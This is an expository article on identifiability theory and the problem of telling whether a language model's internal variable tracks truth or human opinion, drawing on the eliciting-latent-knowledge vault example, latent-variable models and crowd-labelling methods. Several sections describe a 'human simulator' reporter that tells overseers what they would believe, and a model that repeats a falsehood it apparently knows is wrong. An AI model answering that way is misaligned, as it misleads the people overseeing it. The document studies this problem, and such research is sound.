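# Identifiability theory and a language model's internal truth variable

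## Why "true" and "a human would say so" are hard to tell apart

Identifiability theory is the part of statistics that studies which hidden quantities data can determine, and which would remain undetermined even with unlimited data. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and developers usually then train them on people's ratings of their answers. Such a model may learn an internal quantity that represents whether a claim is true, one that represents whether people would say it is true, or both. The two quantities have the same value for most claims, so it is hard to find out which one a model has learned, or which one its answers depend on.

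Biologists and people who remember their school biology correctly say that a human body cell normally has 46 chromosomes, but in 1950 biologists and their students agreed just as firmly on the wrong number, 48. According to Ferguson-Smith (2015), *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, Theophilus Painter settled on 48 in the early 1920s although his best cells showed only 46, and at least 40 studies then confirmed his number before Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected it in 1956. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that several other scientists had already counted 46 but blamed their own faulty technique.

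Suppose one question-answering system gives the true answer and another gives whatever answer people would give. If they are asked today whether human body cells hold 46 chromosomes, both say yes. If they had been asked in 1950 whether the cells hold 48, the first would have said no and the second yes, because people then believed the number was 48. Asking more questions that people answer correctly would not tell the systems apart. A tester would need a question that people get wrong and would have to know the right answer already, which hardly anyone did for the chromosome question in 1950.

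### Truth, opinion and reports as a graph

Statisticians call a variable latent when it helps produce the data but is not itself recorded in them. Neptune was once latent. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle then saw it through a telescope in September 1846. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a variable can be latent for one observer and observable for another.

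For any claim, the truth variable T is "yes" if the claim is true and "no" if it is false. The human-answer variable H is "yes" if people would call the claim true. Both are latent. Datasets usually contain reports (R1, R2, R3 and so on), each the verdict of one person or text, such as a textbook's sentence, a student's exam answer or a rater's tick. A report is a noisy copy of H, since people misread questions and textbooks have misprints. Some datasets also contain a measurement M, which is evidence that depends on T without going through H, such as an instrument reading or a computer-checked proof.

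A causal graph shows how these variables hang together, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly influences:

T → H → R1, R2, R3

T → M

The arrow from T to H is there because people often do find out what is the case. It is an imperfect connection, and superstition, poor microscopes and deference to a famous colleague all help to set H as well. In the language of probability, the graph amounts to a way of splitting up the joint distribution, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

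P(T, H, R1, R2, R3, M) = P(T) · P(H | T) · P(R1 | H) · P(R2 | H) · P(R3 | H) · P(M | T)

T appears in the factors for H and M, but not in the factors for the reports, so P(T | H, R1, R2, R3) = P(T | H). This means that once H is known, the reports add nothing about T. If forty textbooks repeat that the number is 48, a reader can be very sure that biologists believe it, but the textbooks give no more evidence about cells than that belief does.

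Real documents are messier than the graph. Each of the forty chromosome studies was partly a reading of a microscope slide and partly a judgment by someone who expected 48, and nobody can now say in what proportion. Sometimes the two can be seen separately in one document. The 1953 book *The Facts of Life* printed a photograph of a human cell's chromosomes, taken from a researcher who had himself published the count of 48. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* notes that a close look at the picture shows 46. In the graph's terms, the photograph was an M and the literature around it consisted of Rs. Tjio and Levan settled the matter with better measurements, using cultured cells and a treatment that spread the chromosomes out so that they no longer overlapped. They found 46 in 252 of 256 cells.

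A language model processes text in stages, and each stage produces a long list of numbers, the activations. If the model holds anything like T or H, it is somewhere in those numbers. To look for it, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Its score is w · a + b, where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. The researcher runs several hundred statements through the model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the score is positive for statements labeled "true" and negative for the rest. The weights w then define a direction in the space of activations.

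The labels, though, come from people. If people are right about every statement in the set, a direction that represents T fits the labels as well as one that represents H, so the probe may have found either direction or a blend of the two.

### The guarded diamond

The standard description of this difficulty comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which uses the example of an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for a person to run, so an AI system runs them. The system is built around a predictor, a network that predicts the camera's next footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions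 that lead to good-looking footage.

Some of those actions produce footage that looks good even though the diamond is gone. They might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond whatever happens in the room. A predictor that gets the footage right in such a case must somehow have accounted for the tampering, because the footage depends on it. The network therefore contains information that the people watching the screen don't have.

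The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues call this output the reporter, and it shares the predictor's internal computation. Developers have no reliable answers for scenes they can't understand, so they train the reporter on easy scenes, where they would notice any tampering, and hope it also answers correctly about the hard ones.

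To see how that hope could fail, suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a causal graph with probabilities attached. The human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for each point in space that records what is there. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, locates the diamond using the predictor's nodes and converts the result into the human's terms, so it reports the predictor's own estimate of T. Another, the *human simulator*, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would conclude, so it reports H.

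Training cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator if the human labels contain no mistakes. Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. On the easy scenes the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if people label 1,000 scenes and a convincing fake fools them in ten, the direct translator disagrees with those ten labels, while the human simulator matches them all. Removing the ten bad labels makes the two losses equal again. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, makes the same point with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A million scenes in which the diamond is safe and people say that it is safe are consistent with both reporters.

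Better data can rule out some reporters that imitate humans, but not all of them. Suppose a skilled operator steals the diamond in ways that fool the people watching, then labels the scenes herself. A reporter that imitates the watchers gets those scenes wrong. But the operator thought of her tricks with human concepts, so a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, one who checks for every trick a person might think of, fits her labels as well as the direct translator does. It still fails on a trick that depends on physics no human understands. There is a different H, or version of "what people would say", for a casual observer, a careful one and an expert with AI assistance, and ruling out one leaves the others possible.

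Another idea is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the penalty ought to favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human model has a fixed size, whereas the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor is large and alien enough, simulating a human becomes simpler than translating. They want a method that works in the worst case, and they grant that their examples of such predictors are not especially realistic. Their reply therefore shows that penalizing complexity is not guaranteed to work, but it does not establish how often the penalty would help in practice.

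*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still describes the problem in terms of the two reporters. Friedl and colleagues prefer the term "evaluation simulator", because the grader need not be a person, and they give a more ordinary example. A model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the difference appears only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to catch.

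### Truthful and honest

The direct translator can be wrong, because the predictor can be wrong. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the system itself considers most probable. In the notation of Friedl and colleagues, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, given what the system has observed, its own model of the world assigns Y = y at least as high a probability as any other value.

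Their example of honesty without truthfulness is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99 times in 100. On the hundredth occasion they make a mistake, the referee repeats it, and the call is honest but false. For truthfulness without honesty, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) turns to Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, wants to mislead his interrogators about where his comrade is hiding. He believes the man is with his cousins and says that he is in the cemetery. By bad luck the comrade has gone to the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. (The encyclopedia uses "truthful" for statements that the speaker believes, which is close to what "honest" means here.)

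*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, connects honesty to truthfulness by defining a system as "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. An honest system states only what it believes, so honesty ensures truthfulness only if the system is also undeluded. The proposal also points out that a system could satisfy a rule of honesty in an unwelcome way, by coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

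Testing a system for honesty also requires some access to what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to elicit a model's beliefs with separate prompts. It scores honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing those beliefs with the facts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when there is no access to a system's beliefs.

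A single answer reveals little about which reporter produced it. Suppose the human simulator's answer on an easy scene is that the diamond is safe. The answer is truthful because the diamond is safe, and honest because it matches the predictor's own estimate, even though the reporter produced it by predicting what a person would think.

### Three separate questions

A model may have no variable for truth at all. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes some possibilities for a model that can write as different personas, some reliable and some not. Its activations might contain only a variable for whether the current persona would call the claim true, in which case nobody could read the right answer from them while an unreliable persona was speaking. They might instead represent what each persona knows at all times. A third possibility is that the model keeps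 one central representation and adjusts its output to suit the context. That representation might be of truth or only of what a typical persona thinks, so the problem of distinguishing T from H would remain.

Suppose the model does hold something that separates true claims from false ones in every test so far. The identifiability question is whether unlimited data of the kind observed, together with one's assumptions, would determine if that variable is T or H. Collecting more of the same data may therefore not help.

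The model's answers may not come from the variable. In the vault, the predictor has taken the tampering into account, but the human simulator doesn't use that information. Something similar could happen with ordinary text. *Truthful AI* reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, repeated the common saying that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines asking such a model whether the saying is true and being told that it is only a superstition. If so, the model had the information to answer correctly the first time but didn't use it.

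## What it means for a hidden variable to be identifiable

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of the observed data. With θ for the parameters and P(x; θ) for the distribution they produce, the condition is:

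if P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every possible observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂

If a coin model's only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because the share of heads in an endless series of flips equals that probability. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. People cannot find out which pair the computer is using, however many flips they watch.

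Few interesting models pass this strict test, so statisticians usually require only that θ₁ and θ₂ be equal up to some named change. For the simulated coin, that change is multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give the general version for latent variables. A mixing function f turns the latent variables z into data, so that x = f(z), perhaps with some noise. Let m be any invertible recoding of the latent variables. Replacing z with m(z), and f with a function that undoes m and then applies f, produces exactly the same data. If the model's assumptions allow both the new mixing function and the new latent distribution, no data can rule m out. The residual ambiguity is the set of all recodings that the assumptions allow in this way. With no assumptions about f or the distribution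 of z, this set contains every invertible recoding.

A quantity can be identifiable and still hard to estimate. An analyst can estimate a coin's bias only roughly from ten flips, but much more precisely from ten thousand. Papers such as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) study how much data an analyst needs, whereas identifiability concerns whether any amount would be enough.

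Good prediction doesn't show that a hidden variable is identifiable either, since both settings of the simulated coin predict the next flip equally well. Moran and Aragam point out that researchers have made remarkable progress in generating realistic text and images without understanding the variables inside their models.

A variable can be identifiable without having a clear meaning. Principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the directions in which they vary most, gives well-defined factors that are often hard to interpret. Even a factor that tracks "size" might represent physical size, file size or population. Moran and Aragam write that researchers often need outside information, such as labels, to determine what a variable means.

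### A truth score and a popularity score

Suppose that every claim has a truth score t and a popularity score h. Across claims the two scores are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Real truth and popularity are correlated, but independence keeps the arithmetic short.) An analyst sees neither score, only two mixtures of them:

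x₁ = 3t + h

x₂ = t + 3h

Now rotate the scores by 45 degrees to get two new ones:

u = (t + h)/√2

v = (h − t)/√2

The same data are also mixtures of u and v, with different weights:

x₁ = 2√2·u − √2·v

x₂ = 2√2·u + √2·v

The new scores, u and v, each have variance 1, like the old ones. Their covariance is half the variance of h minus half the variance of t, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v are independent standard normal scores, as the analyst assumed t and h to be, and the data provide no evidence for one pair over the other.

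Any rotation about the origin, not just one of 45 degrees, leaves the joint density of t and h unchanged. The density is exp(−(t² + h²)/2)/2π, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin, and rotation doesn't change that distance.

The two pairs mean very different things. The value of u is 0 both for an unpopular truth (t = 1, h = −1) and for a popular falsehood (t = −1, h = 1). An analyst who mistook u for the truth score would do well on popular truths and unpopular falsehoods, but could not separate truth from falsehood when people are wrong.

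The analyst can't rule out the rotated variables u and v because t and h are normally distributed. If t and h were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the claims would fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation would turn it into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, u is at its maximum and v must be zero, so u and v are not independent and the analyst can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to rule out wrong rotations. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that, under suitable assumptions, an analyst can recover independent non-normal variables from linear mixtures, except for their order, scale and starting point. The analyst would then have two scores but still not know which one is truth.

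### Grades of identifiability

Identifiability is exact if only one parameter setting fits, as with the ordinary coin. It is generic if this holds for almost all parameter values, meaning that the exceptions take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a plane. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) proves generic identifiability, up to relabelling, for certain networks of yes/no latent variables.

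Ignoring exceptions that a random draw would never hit can be unsafe, because people sometimes choose them on purpose. For example, if the rate at which people answer wrongly is a parameter, a generic theorem could leave out a rate of exactly zero because it is a single point. A developer who removes every mistaken label from a dataset is aiming for that point, where T and H coincide.

Identifiability up to swapping labels means that the analyst can recover the variables but can't tell which is which. Zhang and colleagues consider this the best one can expect with discrete latent variables, and an advantage over continuous ones, whose numerical values usually have no stable meaning. But a yes/no variable can also be replaced by a combination of variables. T and H together have four possible states. Let A be "yes" if people are right about the claim, that is, if T and H agree. Then T and A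 describe the same four states as T and H. There are 24 ways to code four states with two yes/no variables. Eight use T and H, possibly swapped or with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and the other sixteen replace T or H with A. Identifying T and H therefore requires a condition that rules out those sixteen. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* imposes such a condition on the model, and its supplement gives an example where the condition fails. In that example, which has four latent variables and twelve observed ones, two parameter settings yield the same observed distribution, although no swapping of the latent variables turns one into the other.

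Identifiability up to a linear map is weaker. Each recovered variable may be a weighted sum of all the actual hidden variables, as u is of t and h. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) obtains this weaker form of identifiability for one layer of GPT-style language models. If truth is one of the hidden variables, it equals some weighted sum of the recovered ones, but the analyst doesn't know the weights.

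Identifiability up to relabelling each variable separately is much more useful for telling truth from popularity. It means that each recovered variable depends on only one true hidden variable, though its scale may be stretched and the variables may be in a different order. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) calls this element-wise indeterminacy, and *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) distinguishes a stricter version that allows only reordering and rescaling. Both versions keep truth and popularity in separate variables, but leave open which variable is truth and above what score a claim counts as true.

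A quantity is partially identifiable when the data and assumptions narrow it only to a range. Suppose that people call 70% of a set of claims true, and that they are wrong about at most 10% of the set. Then between 60% and 80% of the claims are true. Asking more people the same questions wouldn't narrow this range, but a smaller maximum error rate would.

### Nonlinear mixing

The mixtures x₁ and x₂ were linear. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, non-normality no longer helps. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that infinitely many sets of independent variables could always have produced the data in this case. They generalized a construction Darmois found in 1952.

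To see how the construction works, let x₁ be the share of people who endorse a claim in a poll, and x₂ a fact-checker's score for it. Both depend on truth and on popularity. Now define z as the claim's percentile on x₂ among claims with the same poll result:

z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

If 80% of people endorse a claim, and its fact-checker's score beats 30% of the other claims with 80% endorsement, then z = 0.3. At every level of endorsement z is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it is independent of the poll result. Together, z and the poll result determine x₂. The poll result therefore qualifies as one of the hidden independent causes, even though we assumed it was a mixture of truth and popularity. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) rightly calls this absurd. The fact-checker's score would qualify just as well, and so would any number of combinations of the two. Hyvärinen and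 colleagues explain that assuming particular distributions for the hidden variables doesn't help, because the analyst can transform x₁ and z to have those distributions.

The argument requires that the observations be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Time series, or data from several environments, can escape it.

Machine-learning researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to build "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position in an image. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible in general from unlabelled data alone. The proof extends the rotation to any independent continuous variables by converting each variable to its percentile and then to a standard normal value,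 rotating the normal values, and reversing the two conversions.

For example, let the truth and popularity scores both be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and take a claim with truth 0.84 and popularity 0.50. The corresponding normal values are 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.71 and −0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.24. If the truth score drops to 0.50 while popularity stays at 0.50, both new scores move to 0.50. So each new score depends on both old ones, yet the new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old pair and, with a suitably adjusted mixing function, generates exactly the same data. A method that finds one pair has therefore missed the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this is so even with infinite data.

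The theorem applies to independent latent variables, which T and H are not, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. They also grant that real data may have structure that a learning method happens to exploit. To test how often this happens, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods and 50 random seeds per setting, and scored the results against the known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some runs did well, but no score computed without labels reliably identified them. Settings that had scored well on another dataset, by the same measure, did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 59% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

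These were small image models from 2018, so the percentages don't apply to language models, but the practical danger does. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) still warn in *Mechanistic Independence* that without identifiability, different training runs may encode incompatible factors.

### Many observed variables

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, give a more encouraging result for a narrower kind of model, one that psychologists use to analyse tests. There are p yes/no responses. In the case of two latent variables, t and h, the probability that response j is "yes" is

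F(βⱼ + aⱼt + bⱼh)

where F is a fixed S-shaped curve, βⱼ sets how common "yes" is, and the loadings aⱼ and bⱼ set how strongly the response depends on each latent variable. The distribution of the latent variables is unknown, and the analyst has to learn it along with the parameters.

Exact identifiability then fails for almost every parameter setting. A change in the latent distribution can cancel any sufficiently small change to the parameters, leaving the probability of every response pattern the same. This is roughly because p yes/no responses have only 2ᵖ patterns, whereas the latent distribution can vary in infinitely many ways. Fixing its mean, its variance and any finite number of further moments doesn't restore identifiability.

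But the undetectable changes are tiny. Cui and Xu prove that parameters that give the same observed distribution can differ by at most C·exp(−c(log p)²), where C and c are positive constants. This bound shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. In a simulation with one latent variable and only six responses, they could multiply all the loadings by up to about 1 + 10⁻³⁴ without changing the observed distribution. The ambiguity was larger with three latent variables. The bound for the latent distribution is looser and shrinks only like 1/√p. Still, with many responses, estimates can be accurate even without exact identifiability. The proof covers only this one layer of yes/no responses, and Cui and Xu leave more general models to future work.

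Even an ambiguity of 10⁻³⁴ does not separate truth from popularity, because Cui and Xu count two solutions as identical if one is a rotation of the other. Their distance compares the βⱼ and the products aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ, which rotation leaves unchanged. With the weights from the earlier example, the product of the first mixture with itself is 3² + 1² = 10 before the 45-degree rotation and (2√2)² + (√2)² = 10 after it. The measured ambiguity between "truth and popularity" and "u and v" is therefore exactly zero, so an analyst can know the parameters to 34 decimal places in this sense without knowing which direction is truth. Further assumptions can fix the directions, but someone still has to label them, for instance with an anchor, a claim whose truth is already known and on which people are wrong.

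If a truth variable has only a weak effect on responses, it may also be impossible to tell from the data that it exists. Cui and Xu show that if an additional independent latent variable has small enough loadings, a model without it can produce exactly the same observed distribution, given a slight adjustment to the distribution of the remaining variables. For example, if people's responses depend heavily on popularity and only very slightly on the part of truth that popularity doesn't capture, a model with popularity alone might fit perfectly.

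More responses help only if they carry information about both variables. The bound requires the loadings together to cover every latent direction. If all the responses are reports and h represents what people believe, every aⱼ is zero and the condition fails no matter how many reports there are.

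## Recovering the truth from several people's reports

When several clinicians question the same patient, they may write down different answers, and often nobody knows which is right. If the senior clinician's answers are assumed to be correct, then whenever the senior is wrong, anyone who gave the right answer is counted as wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate every observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Researchers now use their model to combine labels from crowd workers and from language models that grade other models' output.

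The right answer is a latent variable in this model. Each observer has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the observer records each possible answer for each possible right answer. The key assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the right answer is fixed, one observer's mistake carries no information about whether another observer has made one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this assumption as a simplification of reality but the model as very useful in practice.

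To fit the model, an analyst first guesses the right answers, for example by majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with the guesses. The analyst then recalculates how probable each possible right answer is, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure, although *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody understood the model's identifiability at the time.

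### Why three views are enough

Suppose that the answers are yes or no, that the right answer is a fair coin flip, and that observer i gives the right answer with probability pᵢ whichever it is. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. If the observers are conditionally independent, the correlation between any two of them is

cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for an observer who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right. Two observers give one equation with two unknowns. If their correlation is 0.64, both may be right 90% of the time, or one may always be right and the other 82% of the time. A third observer brings the number of equations to three, with three unknowns, and they have a solution:

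(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

If all three correlations are 0.64, then 2p − 1 is either 0.8 for every observer or −0.8 for every observer. This means that either each observer is right 90% of the time or each is right 10% of the time. The two solutions are the same model with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so the model is identifiable up to label swapping.

Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem covers observers with any number of possible answers and any pattern of errors. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) applies it to many latent class models, in which each case belongs to one of r hidden classes. The theorem concerns three observers whose answers are independent given the class. Each observer has a table with one row per class, giving the probabilities of that observer's possible answers. The table's Kruskal rank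 is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the distribution of the observed answers determines all three tables and the sizes of the classes, up to swapping the class labels.

With two classes, the ranks must add up to 6. A view has rank 2 if the two classes give it different distributions of answers, so three informative views are just enough. If one observer guesses at random, the two rows of their matrix are identical, so their view has rank 1 and the sum is only 5. Because of such exceptions, identifiability is only generic.

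An analyst with more than three observers can group them into three composite views. Allman and colleagues use this grouping to show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no observers are generically enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three observers for two classes and five for four. Having more equations than parameters does not guarantee that the parameters can be recovered. They cite an example by Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes/no variables, which has 14 parameters and 15 independent observed probabilities. The set of distributions that the model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit.

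### What reports alone determine

Now let the truth variable T be a fair coin flip, and let the human-answer variable H equal T with probability q, so that q is how often people are right. Three reports each copy H with probability 0.9, independently of one another. Whatever q is, H is also a fair coin flip, because it is "yes" with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. The probability that all three reports are "yes" is therefore

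½ · 0.9³ + ½ · 0.1³ = 0.365

The probability that all three are "no" is the same, and each of the six split patterns has a probability of 0.045. None of these numbers depends on q, so the reports would have the same distribution whether people were always right or right only half the time.

An analyst who applies Dawid and Skene's method to these reports finds correlations of 0.64 and concludes that each reporter is 90% accurate. That figure correctly estimates how often a reporter states the common opinion, H. The reporter states the truth, T, with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is only 74% if q is 0.8. Three "yes" reports then make it 99.9% probable that H is "yes" but only 80% probable that T is. A thousand more reports would make the analyst more certain of H but leave the probability for T at 80%. A Bayesian predictor trained mostly on reports would face the same limit.

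The formula for r classes does not make T recoverable when T affects the reports only through H. T and H together have four possible states, and by that formula five yes/no reports should generically be enough to recover all four. But because the reports depend only on H, popular truths and popular falsehoods produce the same distribution of reports. Allman and colleagues point out that when two classes produce the same distribution of observations, an analyst can move probability from one to the other without changing the data. Every model with this graph is therefore among the exceptions that the generic theorem leaves out.

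Facts that the reports themselves don't supply could help. For instance, suppose the analyst knew that 70% of the claims were true and that people were equally likely to be wrong about true and false claims. People would then accept a share 0.3 + 0.4q of the claims, and the analyst could calculate q from that share.

### One measurement

Add a measurement M that equals T with probability m and whose errors are independent of people's errors. The analyst cannot see H directly but can compare M with the reports. Suppose that each report agrees with M on 71.6% of claims, a correlation of 0.432. The analyst already knows that the correlation between a report and H is 0.8. Dividing 0.432 by 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.54 between H and M, which means that they agree on 77% of claims. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

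qm + (1 − q)(1 − m) = 0.77

This can be rewritten as

(2q − 1)(2m − 1) = 0.54

If people and the instrument are both better than chance, q can be anything from 0.77, with a perfect instrument, to 1, with an instrument that is right 77% of the time. Two of the possible solutions show what is at stake:

| | q = 0.8, m = 0.95 | q = 0.95, m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| H and M agree | 77% | 77% |
| Probability that the claim is true if H and M are both "yes" | 98.7% | 98.7% |
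| Probability that the claim is true if H is "yes" and M is "no" | 17.4% | 82.6% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. In the first solution, people are right and the instrument is wrong with probability 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04, while people are wrong and the instrument is right with probability 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.19. So people are right in about 17% of the disagreements (0.04/0.23). The second solution exchanges the two probabilities. Both solutions fit the reports and the measurement exactly, however many claims the analyst collects.

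In every solution, a claim is at least 97.7% likely to be true if H and M are both "yes". If H is "yes" and M is "no", the probability can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the solution. The data therefore settle the claims on which people and the instrument agree, but not the 23% on which they disagree.

Gu (2022), in *Blessing of Dependence*, proves that this is a general problem. The theorem covers models in which each observed variable depends on just one of several yes/no latent variables, and the latent variables may depend on one another in any way. If a latent variable has only one observed variable of its own, as T has only M, the model is not even locally identifiable, meaning that other parameters arbitrarily close to the true ones fit equally well. In one numerical example, Gu constructs 150 alternative sets of parameters that all give exactly the same probabilities for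 the observed data.

### A second measurement

Call the first measurement M1, and add a second, M2, that is independent of the others given T. Suppose the correlations are 0.54 between H and M1, 0.48 between H and M2, and 0.72 between M1 and M2. The analyst now has three views of T, namely H and the two measurements, and can use the same formula as for three observers:

(2q − 1)² = 0.54 · 0.48 / 0.72 = 0.36

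So 2q − 1 is 0.6 and people are right 80% of the time, up to swapping true and false. The same calculation shows that M1 is right 95% of the time and M2 90%. With true and false swapped, the three figures are 20%, 5% and 10%.

The second measurement rules out the solution in which people are right 95% of the time. It also helps with individual disputes. If H is "yes" and M1 is "no", the claim has a 17% chance of being true before anyone looks at M2. A "yes" from M2 raises this to 65%, and a "no" lowers it to 2%.

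People's opinions contribute to this result even though they are often wrong. If people guessed at random, H would have zero correlation with both measurements, and the analyst would know only that (2m₁ − 1)(2m₂ − 1) = 0.72. The same kind of ambiguity as before would remain, now between two instruments. Gu proves more generally that if every latent variable has exactly two observed variables, the error rates of a latent variable's observations are identifiable if and only if that latent variable depends on the others. With three observed variables for each latent variable, the model is identifiable whether or not the latent variables depend on one another.

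Estimates can also be inaccurate close to the exception. Gu generated 100 random sets of parameters for a model with two latent variables, simulated 200 datasets of 10,000 cases from each set, and estimated the parameters from the simulated data. The largest errors occurred where the latent variables were nearly independent. The theorems do not cover the opposite extreme, a population in which people are never wrong, because they assume that every combination of latent values sometimes occurs.

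In practice a measurement may also depend on people's opinions, for example if the person reading the instrument expects a certain result. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, allow each observed variable to depend on any number of yes/no latent variables, in any way. They prove that, at least for observations with a finite number of possible values, each latent variable must then influence at least three observed ones. Two measurements, M1 and M2, were enough in the earlier example because the analyst assumed that their accuracy didn't depend on H.

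Lee and Gu's sufficient condition, which they call "double triangular", concerns only which latent variables influence which observations. For T and H, the analyst could pair R1 with M1 and R2 with M2. In each pair, the report must depend on H alone, while the measurement must depend on T and may also depend on H. The remaining observations, such as R3 and a third measurement M3, must include at least one that depends on T and one that depends on H.

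Recovering the latent variables' own distribution also requires that T influence at least one observation that H does not, and vice versa. At least one measurement must therefore be free of people's opinions. Otherwise, the analyst could again replace T with A, which is "yes" when people are right about a claim, because any measurement that depends on T and H can be rewritten to depend on A and H without changing the graph. A measurement that depends on T alone rules this out, because rewriting it would make it depend on both A and H.

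### When measurements share people's errors

The reports are not conditionally independent given T, because when people are wrong about a claim, most of the reports are wrong together. Dawid and Skene's method accounts for this pattern by recovering H. Measurements can also be wrong together.

Suppose that people are right about 80% of claims and that an analyst has two instruments. On a random half of the claims, chosen separately for each instrument, it shows the truth. On the other half a technician "corrects" the reading to match what everyone believes. Each instrument then agrees with H on 90% of claims, and the instruments agree with each other on 90%, so all three correlations are 0.8. An analyst who assumes conditional independence calculates

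(2q − 1)² = 0.8 · 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.8

and concludes that people are right 94.7% of the time. The model fits perfectly, so nothing warns the analyst. On one claim in ten, exactly one instrument contradicts people. People are wrong about every one of these claims, because an uncorrected reading is always true and a corrected one never contradicts people. The fitted model nevertheless gives people a 95% chance of being right about each of them.

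A third instrument of the same kind would leave all the correlations at 0.8, and the model could still fit them. The only sign of a problem would be that people and all three instruments agreed on 82.5% of claims, while the fitted model predicted 80.5%.

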